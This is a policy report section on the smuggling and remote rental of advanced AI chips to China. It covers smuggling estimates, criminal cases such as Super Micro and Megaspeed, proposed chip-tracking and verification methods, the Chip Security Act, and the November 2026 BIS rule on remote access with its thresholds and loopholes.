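### Estimates of how many chips reach China

Researchers estimate total smuggling from the evidence they can see, mainly prosecutions, press investigations and sellers' listings. The think tank CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where sellers gave their stock, listings for servers averaged about 1,200 chips and listings for separate cards about 400. From these figures, CNAS estimated that about 100,000 H100s were on offer in December 2024, but it called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can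 exaggerate their stock, and two sellers can advertise the same chips.

Press investigations suggest that large deals were common by then. In written testimony to the House science committee, Allen cites journalists at The Information who interviewed members of eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of completed deals worth more than $100 million. If the chips were all H100s at $25,000 each, the price in one case that Epoch AI lists, the eight networks' deals would total at least 32,000 chips.

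| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | About 20,000 to 800,000 |
| Financial Times | April to July 2025 | More than $1 billion of chips, or about 44,000 H100e | None given |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter | Up to the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100e | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Up to the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

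Epoch AI reports the ranges in the table as 90% ranges. CNAS's announcement, *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China ...* (2025), describes its range more loosely, as 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips. Epoch AI also converted the Financial Times figure to H100e, assuming that $1 billion bought about 24,000 chips, more than half of them B200s.

Epoch AI made two estimates and combined them. For one, it added up the chips that prosecutors and reporters say went missing or were on their way to China in 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100e. It then reduced the total because some allegations may be wrong, and increased it because most smuggling probably goes unnoticed. With its central assumptions that 80% of the reported amount is accurate and that 25% of smuggling comes to light, a simple version of the calculation is:

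282,000 × 0.80 ÷ 0.25 = about 900,000 H100e

Epoch AI's own estimate from this method is lower, about 530,000, partly because it also discounts the two largest cases, which together account for almost nine-tenths of the 282,000. The detection rate affects the estimate most, because the top of Epoch AI's range for it is eight times the bottom.

For the other estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of Chinese sellers by the chips each one sells. It assumed 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Values near the middle of both ranges on a logarithmic scale, such as 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, would give a total of 120,000 chips for that year. Epoch AI then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This method gives about 700,000 H100e for the two years.

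The estimates are only partly independent. ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI based its count of sellers on CNAS's model. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical seller handles, the error probably affects all three estimates. Epoch AI's count of reported cases is a better check because it relies mostly on indictments and named companies.

Customs records provide separate evidence of diversion. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China (summarised in its *Geopolitics of AI*). At the mix of chips and prices in the Super Micro case described below, the $3.2 billion difference would equal about 180,000 H100e. The gap fits other evidence of smuggling through Malaysia, but the two countries may classify or date the same shipments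 differently, and some of the servers may not have held AI chips.

Individual shipments are much harder to document. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. These findings confirm that smuggling happens but are little help in estimating its scale, because C4ADS counted only chips that the records named explicitly.

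### Smuggled chips compared with lawful purchases

Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers brought about 660,000 H100e of computing power into China, more than the roughly 400,000 H100e that Nvidia had sold there lawfully since 2022. China's lawful purchases from all companies, together with the chips it made itself, came to about 1.2 million H100e. Smuggled chips therefore made up about a third of China's total, though Epoch AI's range runs from a fifth to more than half. They made up about 3% of the world's stock.

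The comparison with lawful Nvidia sales depends heavily on the unit. About 1.5 million H20s made up more than half of those 400,000 H100e, and H100e understates how much inference an H20 can do. The chips Chinese companies bought lawfully were therefore probably more useful than the smuggled chips for some inference, while the smuggled chips added more capacity for training.

Epoch AI's data on who owns the world's chips lists smuggled chips separately from those of official Chinese customers. Smuggling does not change the world total, because Epoch AI calculates it mainly from manufacturers' sales, and Nvidia's sales already include the smuggled chips. Epoch AI assumes that few of these chips came from the largest American cloud companies, and that most passed through server makers or smaller Asian cloud companies. It does not know how many of the buyers also bought chips lawfully. These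 figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

### What prosecutors have charged and proved

The criminal cases provide firmer evidence than the market estimates, although courts have not yet tested most of the allegations. In August 2025, federal agents arrested two Chinese nationals living near Los Angeles. The US Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* reports that they are charged with knowingly exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China without licences, which carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. The chips included H100s, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Charges Chinese Nationals With Nvidia Chips Export Breach* (2025), and the alleged exports ran from October 2022, when the controls started, to July 2025.

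A larger case followed on 1 October 2026, when agents arrested Greg Lui, owner of the Californian company EarthMade Computer. Prosecutors accuse him of using false paperwork and shipments through third countries to smuggle more than $300 million of servers to China (US Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) lists the charges as conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money. The servers allegedly went through Malaysia and Singapore, both of which BIS added to its licensing list the following month.

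The EarthMade indictment covers 2023 and 2024, but the case is not in the list of allegations that Epoch AI published in April 2026. Its absence supports Epoch AI's assumption that the known cases were only part of the total. If the allegations are true, the case also shows how late enforcement can come, because the buyers had up to three years to use the servers before the arrest.

The largest case concerns more than $2.5 billion of servers made by Super Micro. Prosecutors charged a co-founder of the company, a former sales manager and a former contractor in March 2026. The contractor pleaded guilty in October. On 8 December, prosecutors also charged a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao, in a new indictment announced in the US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment* (2026). The co-founder has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, while Shao and the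 former sales manager are fugitives, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026).

The December indictment alleges that Shao financed servers for Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, and its customers, and coordinated the servers' shipment to China. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed or Super Micro. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, and Super Micro blames "three rogue individuals" and says it stopped dealing with Megaspeed in February 2025.

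Given these allegations, Epoch AI may have counted some chips twice, which would make its total of known cases too high. Its list contains 141,000 H100e for the Super Micro case and another 111,000 for chips apparently missing from Megaspeed's data centres. In April, Epoch AI thought that Megaspeed and the unnamed company in the Super Micro indictment were separate. The amount that reached China is also uncertain. Epoch AI notes that the March indictment explicitly described only about $510 million of servers as having arrived there, though other passages suggested that more than half of the $2.5 billion did.

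Other cases are smaller but include convictions and failed attempts. The US Department of Justice announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling in an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper, and that authorities had seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. In a Florida case from November 2025, the department says that the defendants exported 400 A100s but that officers stopped two later shipments containing H100s and H200s.

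Checks at the point of sale sometimes work too. The Daily Signal reports that three people charged in 2026 had tried to order 750 servers, 600 of them with restricted chips, for about $170 million. Nvidia and Super Micro alerted federal investigators, and the purchase had failed by February 2024.

### Documents, inspections and returned chips

Most proposals for tracking chips would add checks after the sale. These checks differ in what they can establish and how soon anyone could use them.

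| Check | What a successful check establishes | Readiness | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing documents | The paperwork agrees from the factory to the data centre | Usable now | Staff time, though software could do much of the work |
| Inspecting the site | The sampled chips were there that day | In use | Travel, trained staff and access to the site |
| Asking for a chip back | The owner could produce a particular chip at short notice | Not yet used for export controls | Secure storage and trained staff at embassies |
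| Measuring signal delay | A working chip is within a certain distance of a known server | Early prototype on the H100 | Under $1 million for chip software, then $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for servers |
| Authorising over a mobile network | A working chip is near an approved base station | Simulation only | A radio in every chip package and a private network at every site |
| Metering the workload | How much arithmetic a chip has done | No working prototype | Years of development and new chips |

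Document checks are useful mainly against careless or inexperienced smugglers. *Near-Term Verification Methods* rates their effectiveness as low because people can forge invoices and hide a company's real owners. An exporter can also investigate who owns a new customer before a sale, but this does not show where the chips went afterwards.

An inspection is better evidence, especially if the inspector chooses which chips to see. If 10% of a large fleet has gone missing, a random sample of 29 chips has a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip:

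1 − 0.9^29 = about 0.95

If only 1% of the chips have gone missing, the inspector needs to check 299 chips. This assumes the inspector has a reliable list of which chips should be there and can recognise a substitute. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants showed inspectors non-working replica servers. Inspectors would therefore have to check that machines run, as well as read their labels.

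Remote video inspections are cheaper, but the owner could use AI to fake the footage. An auditor can make that harder by giving staff unexpected instructions, such as opening a particular rack. Alternatively, the owner could be told to send a randomly chosen chip to an American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. This would add little to a data centre's normal maintenance. In a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, staff replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. A smuggler could still send a replica, so embassy staff would have to test the chip.

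BIS has too few resources to do much of this itself. The Trump administration asked Congress for $450 million for the agency for the 2027 financial year, which *Near-Term Verification Methods* considers insufficient. The paper recommends that BIS accredit private auditors, as governments do in other industries. These auditors could inspect more sites, but BIS would have to make sure that they were not lenient with the companies paying them.

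### Locating a chip by signal delay

A signal cannot travel faster than light, so the time a chip takes to answer sets a limit on how far away it can be. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the server measures the time. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre per millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so:

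maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

A chip that responds to a server within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres from it. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to respond to a server in Singapore. A slow response proves much less, because a busy network can also delay the response from a nearby chip.

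Because of that uncertainty, the verifier has to accept some slow answers to avoid accusing honest owners, and a smuggler can use the extra time to relay signals from farther away. *5G CATS* calculates that each extra millisecond lets a smuggler hide about 100 kilometres of fibre. Placing more servers near likely smuggling routes would reduce the extra time a verifier has to allow. The servers would also need protection, since a smuggler who controlled one could falsify its measurements.

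The method works only while a chip is installed, switched on and connected. It could not have tracked the roughly 600,000 H200s sitting in Hong Kong in November 2026. A chip that stops responding may be in China, in a warehouse or broken, so officials would still have to send someone to look. The method also would not locate most of the chips already smuggled, because their owners would have to install the necessary software.

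Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing a version of this system, which will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips. It will estimate a chip's location from delays in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia's existing software for managing fleets of chips is optional, and *5G CATS* notes that the operator can disable or remove it. Such software can help an honest cloud company track its own hardware, but a smuggler has no reason to install it unless a law or sales contract requires it. Even then, the verifier has to notice when the software stops reporting.

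### Authorising a chip over a mobile network

*5G CATS* proposes a system that would also stop a chip from working in the wrong place. Manufacturers would put a 5G radio in the same package as the processor, and a licensed mobile operator would run a private network at each approved data centre. Each time the chip passed a location check, it would receive permission to compute for a short time. If the permission expired, the chip would stop until it passed another check.

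Putting the radio inside the package keeps the check independent of software the chip's owner controls. It also makes timing more predictable if the network uses a 5G service designed for short delays. In simulations, the timing of honest answers varied by about 39 milliseconds on ordinary 5G, enough to hide a relay of 3,900 kilometres. With the faster service, it varied by 2.6 milliseconds, enough to hide a relay of 260 kilometres. The simulated verifier rejected every signal relayed from 300 kilometres away.

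About one in a thousand answers from a compliant chip would still arrive too late. The chip would pause briefly after each late answer, but the verifier would flag it as suspicious only after nine failures in a thousand checks. If these failures are independent, the verifier would wrongly flag a compliant chip about once in a million sets of a thousand checks. False alarms may be more common in practice, because a network fault could delay many answers at once.

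The simulations are far from a working product. They modelled one chip on a network with no other traffic, while a real network would serve hundreds or thousands. They also omitted the proposed defence against fake base stations, which is to check a chip's answers against the mobile operator's records. Existing H100s and B200s lack the required radio, so even a successful design would apply only to future chips.

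### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to verify whether exported AI chips have reached forbidden destinations. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of chip bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that negotiators released an annual defence bill that includes the Act five days later. Both chambers still had to vote on the bill.

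The committee's version gives the Commerce Department a year and lets it choose the method. The department could require location signals, but site inspections could also satisfy the law. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits rather than random ones, which could give a smuggler time to prepare. Rehman is a blogger with no legal training, but the objection is sound. The department could fix this by ordering inspections at short notice, which the text does not forbid.

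In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives reacted in private technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment. The prototype on H100s suggests that Foster is right about basic location checks, but it does not show how well those checks would resist a determined smuggler.

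Opponents also worry about privacy and security. Regular reports from chips could reveal where a company's data centres are and how fast they are growing. A hidden way into a chip could help spies or criminals as well as regulators. In August 2025, Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, argued that chips should have neither backdoors nor kill switches. China's internet regulator had summoned the company days earlier over alleged security risks in the H20, so the subject already mattered to its sales.

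Supporters can reply that a location check needs only a signature and a measurement of time. It does not have to read a customer's data or control the chip, and a rough location is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen. Publishing the design would let outside experts verify that it does nothing more. This answers the objection well for simple location checks, but not for systems that can switch chips off, such as *5G CATS*. Even a harmless check may put off foreign buyers who do not trust the American government.

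### Identifying whose model a chip runs

When Anthropic took over Colossus 1 from SpaceX, the chips stayed in Memphis. A location check would have given the same result the day before and the day after, though a different company's models were running on them. A location check also would not detect a data centre in an approved country renting its chips to a denied buyer. To detect that, a regulator needs information about the customer or the work the chips are doing.

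Cloud companies already have some of it. They know whom they bill, how many chips each customer uses and for how long. An auditor can use these records to estimate how much computing a customer has done:

operations = peak speed × share of peak achieved × seconds used × number of chips

10,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed for 30 days perform about 2 × 10^25 operations. An auditor can work this out without seeing the customer's code or model. But the bill may name a front company, and a developer that owns its chips gets no bill.

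Software can also guess what kind of work a cluster is doing from its use of power, memory and the network. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites classifiers that recognised AI training in ordinary workloads with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested how well the classifiers perform when a customer tries to disguise the work.

A chip could instead keep its own record and sign it, which is called workload attestation. The H100 already counts operations and memory use, but its counters are designed for finding faults, not for preventing an owner from changing the numbers. One proposal would add up to 10,000 small security circuits to each chip, which would stop the chip once it had used its authorised amount of computing. Each circuit would need 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion.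 Another proposal would put a separate processor in a sealed enclosure to monitor everything that enters and leaves the chip. That would be easier to protect, but it might slow the chip down.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such a system, and that it would take another four years to become widespread. If they had started in April 2026, when the paper appeared, the system would be widespread by late 2031 at the earliest. Smugglers and denied buyers would still have the older chips.

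Even a perfect meter would not identify a model's owner, because it would count the same number of operations whether the chips were training Claude, Grok or a Chinese model of the same size. A more advanced system could record a digital fingerprint of the model's weights for a regulator to compare with a list of known models. But changing a single weight changes an exact fingerprint, and a new model would not be on the list. The regulator would still need to know who the customer was, and a customer could stay below a reporting limit by dividing the work among several cloud companies.

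## Renting chips abroad and the November 2026 rule

A Chinese company that cannot buy an H100 may still be able to rent one. It sends its data and code over a network to a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and gets back a trained model or answers for its users, while the chip stays there. American export rules generally allowed this until November 2026. Epoch AI's estimates of China's chips leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so Chinese developers can use more computing power than the estimates suggest.

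### Why renting was not an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) said in a letter to a company that had asked about cloud computing that renting out computing power fell outside the export regulations, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The provider also did not have to ask about its customers' nationality.

BIS still treated a provider as an exporter if it sent controlled software or manuals to a customer. An American still needed a licence to provide a service that they knew would directly help someone build missiles in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere.

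The letter also contains an early example of fungibility weakening an export control. One licence exception let companies export certain computers on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them. The company that wrote to BIS pointed out that a cloud service sends each job to whichever machine is free, so nobody could tell which customer was using which computer. BIS agreed that the condition was impractical in that case and did not apply it.

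In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), BIS extended the same reasoning to software that customers use on a remote server. The customer sends data and receives processed data, but the software stays on the server, so BIS did not consider it exported, even if the customer was a foreign government.

These opinions suited customers who shared machines and used a few processors at a time. But a developer training a large model may reserve thousands of chips for months, and the provider knows which ones. By the 2020s, a Chinese company needed a licence to buy a single H100 but could rent thousands without a licence.

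### Megaspeed and Southeast Asia

Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, became the best-known example of this business. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026), companies such as Megaspeed used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia, then sold the computing power to large Chinese technology companies. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that Malaysia alone has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, though that figure covers data centres of all kinds.

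American officials also suspect Megaspeed of sending chips to China, a separate and more serious accusation because exporting them there without a licence has been illegal since 2022. But renting out chips and smuggling them can be hard to tell apart from outside. A rental business gives a company a good reason to order thousands of chips, and investigators have to visit its data centres to find out whether the chips are still there.

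The investigation has been slow. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) gives a timeline based partly on a joint statement from the Commerce and Justice departments. Officials opened the case in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no-sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected a site and interviewed the company's chief executive at the time.

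On 23 November 2026, 17 months after that inspection, BIS moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. ChinaTechNews.com describes one of them, Apex Enterprise Solutions, as a subsidiary of Alibaba. Anyone sending the seven companies goods covered by the export regulations now needs a licence, which BIS will presumptively deny. BIS cited a significant risk of diversion but did not state that any had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out.

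Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that an American espionage investigation also involves a former Megaspeed executive. China has called the spying allegations "groundless". Liang (2026) reports in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* that the American and Singaporean investigations of the company are continuing.

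### From a chip's destination to its user's headquarters

A company can easily avoid an export rule based on destination by opening an office elsewhere, so in November 2023 BIS added a test based on who owns the buyer. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere outside the United States to a company if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

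Many exporters were unsure whether the 2023 requirement still applied after May 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. That rule had moved the headquarters test for the most powerful chips into a new section of the regulations, alongside the worldwide licence requirement that BIS was abandoning. On 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the bureau was still enforcing the 2023 requirement.

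The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) advised exporters to look up a buyer's ultimate parent before shipping, even if the buyer was in Singapore or the United Arab Emirates. It also warned that some companies might have broken the rule by accident during the year of confusion. BIS allowed genuine data-centre operators to keep using and servicing the chips they already had "until further notice".

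The guidance made it harder for a Chinese company to buy chips through a foreign subsidiary, but it did not mention renting. A Malaysian company with Malaysian owners could still buy the chips and rent them to the same subsidiary.

### What the November rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dealt with renting in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule in force since 19 November. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence", or SI, for AI, following an executive order. Its main provision, § 744.24, is an end-use control, so whether an exporter needs a licence depends on how the chips will be used. An exporter needs one if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to a significant amount of computing power. The control applies in every foreign country, and BIS will review applications case by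 case.

The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the rule narrows the 2009 opinion without overturning it. BIS still does not treat renting as an export, but it can regulate the chips used to provide the service, even after they have arrived. If a data centre starts renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, the owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use, even though no chip has moved. If Colossus 1 had been in Malaysia and its new tenant had been DeepSeek instead of Anthropic, the owner would have needed a licence.

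In export law, "knowledge" includes "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen, so a provider cannot ignore warning signs. If a newly founded company in Singapore wants 5,000 chips and a company in Beijing pays the bills, the provider has good reason to suspect that the customer is Chinese. BIS also expects data centres to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners, whereas in 2009 it told providers they need not ask a customer's nationality. But a provider that investigates properly and is still deceived by a front company may not have the knowledge the rule requires.

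The control also covers indirect access, which should include access through a customer that sublets its chips to a Chinese developer. It has no exemption for foreign-made products with only a small share of American parts, Morrison Foerster notes, so putting the chips in a server built abroad does not avoid it.

Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one will "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for a cloud company that wants to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips, but less so for one that already has all the chips it needs.

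The 90 days could also be enough to finish a large training run. An operator already renting about 33,000 H100s to a Chinese developer could complete one of 10^26 operations before the deadline if the chips averaged 40% of their peak 16-bit speed.

The legality of earlier rentals is less clear. Wiley says export controls did not stop data centres from providing this kind of access before the new rule. Morrison Foerster says BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of past arrangements. The question matters most for a company that bought a data centre's worth of chips for one Chinese tenant, because a regulator might argue that the tenant was the real recipient.

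The table shows how the new rule changes some typical cases.

| Case | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company buys 1,000 H100s for its own data centre in Malaysia | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A Malaysian company buys 1,000 H100s to serve Malaysian customers | No licence | Licence needed |
| A Japanese company rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese developer | No licence, on Wiley's reading | Licence needed |
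| A Japanese company rents 500 H100s to its only Chinese customer | No licence, on Wiley's reading | No licence, because the amount is below the threshold |
| An American company installs 1,000 H100s in Malaysia for American customers | No licence | No licence, if the exporter files reports |

The control does not seem to apply when a Chinese company rents chips that stay in the United States, because BIS describes it as covering exports to, and transfers within, other countries.

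### How much computing the threshold allows

The control applies only above 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the sum of the scores of all the chips that Chinese customers can use. Dividing the threshold by each chip's TPP gives the limit:

- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 758 H100s
- 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = about 333 B200s

The limit for the B300 is about 222 chips, because its faster 4-bit arithmetic gives it a TPP of 54,000. That makes the rule stricter for B300s than for H100s in some kinds of work. For example, 222 B300s have the 8-bit performance of only about 505 H100s.

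A Chinese developer renting just under the limit could do a fair amount of training. If 758 H100s average 40% of their peak 16-bit speed for 90 days, they perform:

758 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 seconds = about 2.3 × 10^24 operations

A training run of 10^26 operations would need about 43 such blocks. One block would take ten and a half years, and the model would be badly out of date by then. Epoch AI estimates that training the protein model AlphaFold 2 took about 3 × 10^21 operations, which the same block could perform in about three hours. The threshold therefore makes it impractical to train a frontier model on one small rented cluster, but still allows specialised models, including some with possible military or biological uses.

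The threshold limits how many chips Chinese customers can use at one time, regardless of how long they use them. A customer can rent 750 H100s for three years without crossing it, but renting 800 for even an afternoon would cross it. This makes the rule simpler to apply, because a provider has to check only how much capacity it has promised. It also fits the aim of stopping frontier training, since developers want to finish a large run within months and so need many chips at once.

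Running a finished model takes fewer chips than training one. A model with a trillion one-byte weights fits on two servers of eight H100s each, so 758 H100s could run 47 copies of it, and each copy could serve many users at once. BIS wrote that it wanted to prevent both the training and the running of advanced models, but at this threshold the rule is much better suited to preventing training.

BIS's abandoned AI Diffusion Rule included an exception for small orders that would have let exporters send a customer up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. That is about 1,700 H100s, more than twice the new limit, and the customer could have added more the next year.

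Law firms also describe the threshold differently. Wiley refers to computing power provided to "an entity" with Chinese headquarters, and Morrison Foerster to power provided to "companies". If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s in the same building, each is below the threshold, but together they have more than six times the permitted amount. Morrison Foerster thinks the threshold and the method of adding up capacity are worth raising in businesses' public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

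### Splitting a job between providers

A developer could try to avoid the threshold by renting one block from each of 43 providers. The blocks would total about 32,600 H100s, enough for a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days if the chips worked as well together as they would in one building. At $1.70 an hour per chip, the average that Epoch AI's figures imply for OpenAI in 2025, the rent would be about $120 million.

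BIS foresaw a simple version of this. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A cloud company with ten connected sites therefore cannot count each site separately if it rents 700 H100s at each to the same Chinese developer.

The rule is harder to apply to unrelated providers. If a customer uses its own software to connect the providers' machines over the internet, the sites might count as linked, but each provider needs a licence only if it knows about the arrangement. A provider that rents out 700 H100s sees an ordinary customer below the limit and has no right to inspect its competitors' accounts. BIS could detect the pattern only by collecting rental records from many companies in many countries and recognising the same customer under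 different names.

Network speed is a bigger obstacle for a single training run. At each step, a model with a trillion weights produces about two terabytes of adjustments, which take 160 seconds to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection. If the run has 100,000 steps in 90 days, each step can last only 78 seconds. The chips would spend most of their time waiting for data unless engineers compressed the adjustments or exchanged them less often. Either change could make the model worse. Differences between the providers' chips would cause further delays.

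Inference is much easier to split up, including the inference developers use to generate training data and to do reinforcement learning. A developer with one large cluster in China and many small rentals abroad could do this work on the rented chips, collect the results at home, and keep the cluster for work that needs a fast network.

Splitting therefore does little to help a developer get around the rule if it needs a single large cluster, which is the case that worries BIS most. It could help a lot with inference, but the developer would have to manage dozens of contracts and pass dozens of customer checks, and one suspicious provider could alert the authorities.

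### The exception for recommender systems

The end-use control does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those of online retailers and social media companies, because BIS says they "do not pose the same national security threat" as other advanced AI. The exception partly addresses the complaint that chip controls block harmless business along with dangerous work. For example, an online retailer with Chinese owners can continue to rent thousands of chips in Singapore to recommend products.

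But those chips can also train a language model. Suppose the retailer rents 10,000 H100s for recommendations, which is 13 times the threshold. If it used them all to train a language model for one week, they would do about as much work as 758 H100s do in 90 days. That change of use would need a licence, but the provider would have to notice it first, and the electricity bill and the number of chips in use would be much the same.

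Software that recognises AI training from a cluster's activity would be of limited help, because recommender systems also need training, and some of the largest use transformers, as language models do. A provider would have to distinguish one kind of AI from another while a customer tried to hide the difference. Workload attestation might eventually make this easier.

A contract could reduce the risk by having the provider run the retailer's recommendation software itself and load nothing else, or by limiting how much data leaves the building. A language model has to be copied out of the building before anyone else can use it, and a file of a terabyte or more is easier to notice than a list of product recommendations. But a retailer that sends large files every day could still hide a model among them.

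A Chinese company can also benefit from the exception without breaking any rule. If it moves its recommendation work from its chips in China to rented chips in Malaysia, it can use the chips at home for language models. The rented chips run only recommendation systems, but the company has more computing power for frontier AI. Large internet companies that do both kinds of work, such as Alibaba and ByteDance, are in the best position to do this. BIS could prevent it only by limiting the computing power that Chinese companies rent for any purpose, which would remove the exception.

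### Licences for five more countries

The rule's second main part requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS considers these countries to have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The threshold of 758 H100s does not apply to this requirement, and exporters need a licence whether or not the buyer has Chinese customers. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting other officials.

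Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an American ultimate parent, do not need these licences if the exporter files reports. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says the reports are monthly. Google can therefore keep equipping its data centres in Malaysia while a local competitor waits for BIS to review an application. The exclusion covers only the five-country requirement, so an American cloud company would still need a licence to rent more than the threshold amount to Chinese customers.

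BIS has some reason to trust American companies more. They have valuable businesses at home that the government can penalise, and Epoch AI assumes that few smuggled chips came from the largest of them. But the exclusion also gives them a commercial advantage over Southeast Asian cloud companies, including those that have never broken a rule.

Smugglers may respond by moving to other countries. C4ADS found that some of the routes to China pass through India, which is not among the five countries. BIS has threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system, so a country that becomes a new smuggling route risks being added to the list.

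### Responses in Washington and industry

Supporters of strict controls welcomed the rule. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, called it "an important step in keeping chips out of ill-intentioned hands" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

The government was divided over the rule. BIS, which is part of the Commerce Department, normally writes chip rules and then asks other departments for comments, but its press release described this one as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who used to work on technology and security at the State Department, told The Wall Street Journal that Commerce had "resisted publishing this rule to the bitter end". TechSpot reports that Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, said his department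 had pushed for months for action on Megaspeed and chip exports, and that Commerce had stood in the way. The division matters for enforcement because BIS now has to review the licence applications.

Jensen Huang had lobbied President Trump to keep export controls loose. Nvidia's board brought him back as chief executive on 23 November, less than two weeks after he resigned, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Nvidia may therefore keep arguing for looser rules.

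Just Security argues that renting out chips gives the United States more control than selling them, and this argument also counts against the rule. If Chinese companies respond by buying more smuggled chips instead of renting, the United States will lose the ability to cut off their access. Thousands of B300s reportedly went on sale after the rule was published, which suggests that this may be happening to some extent.

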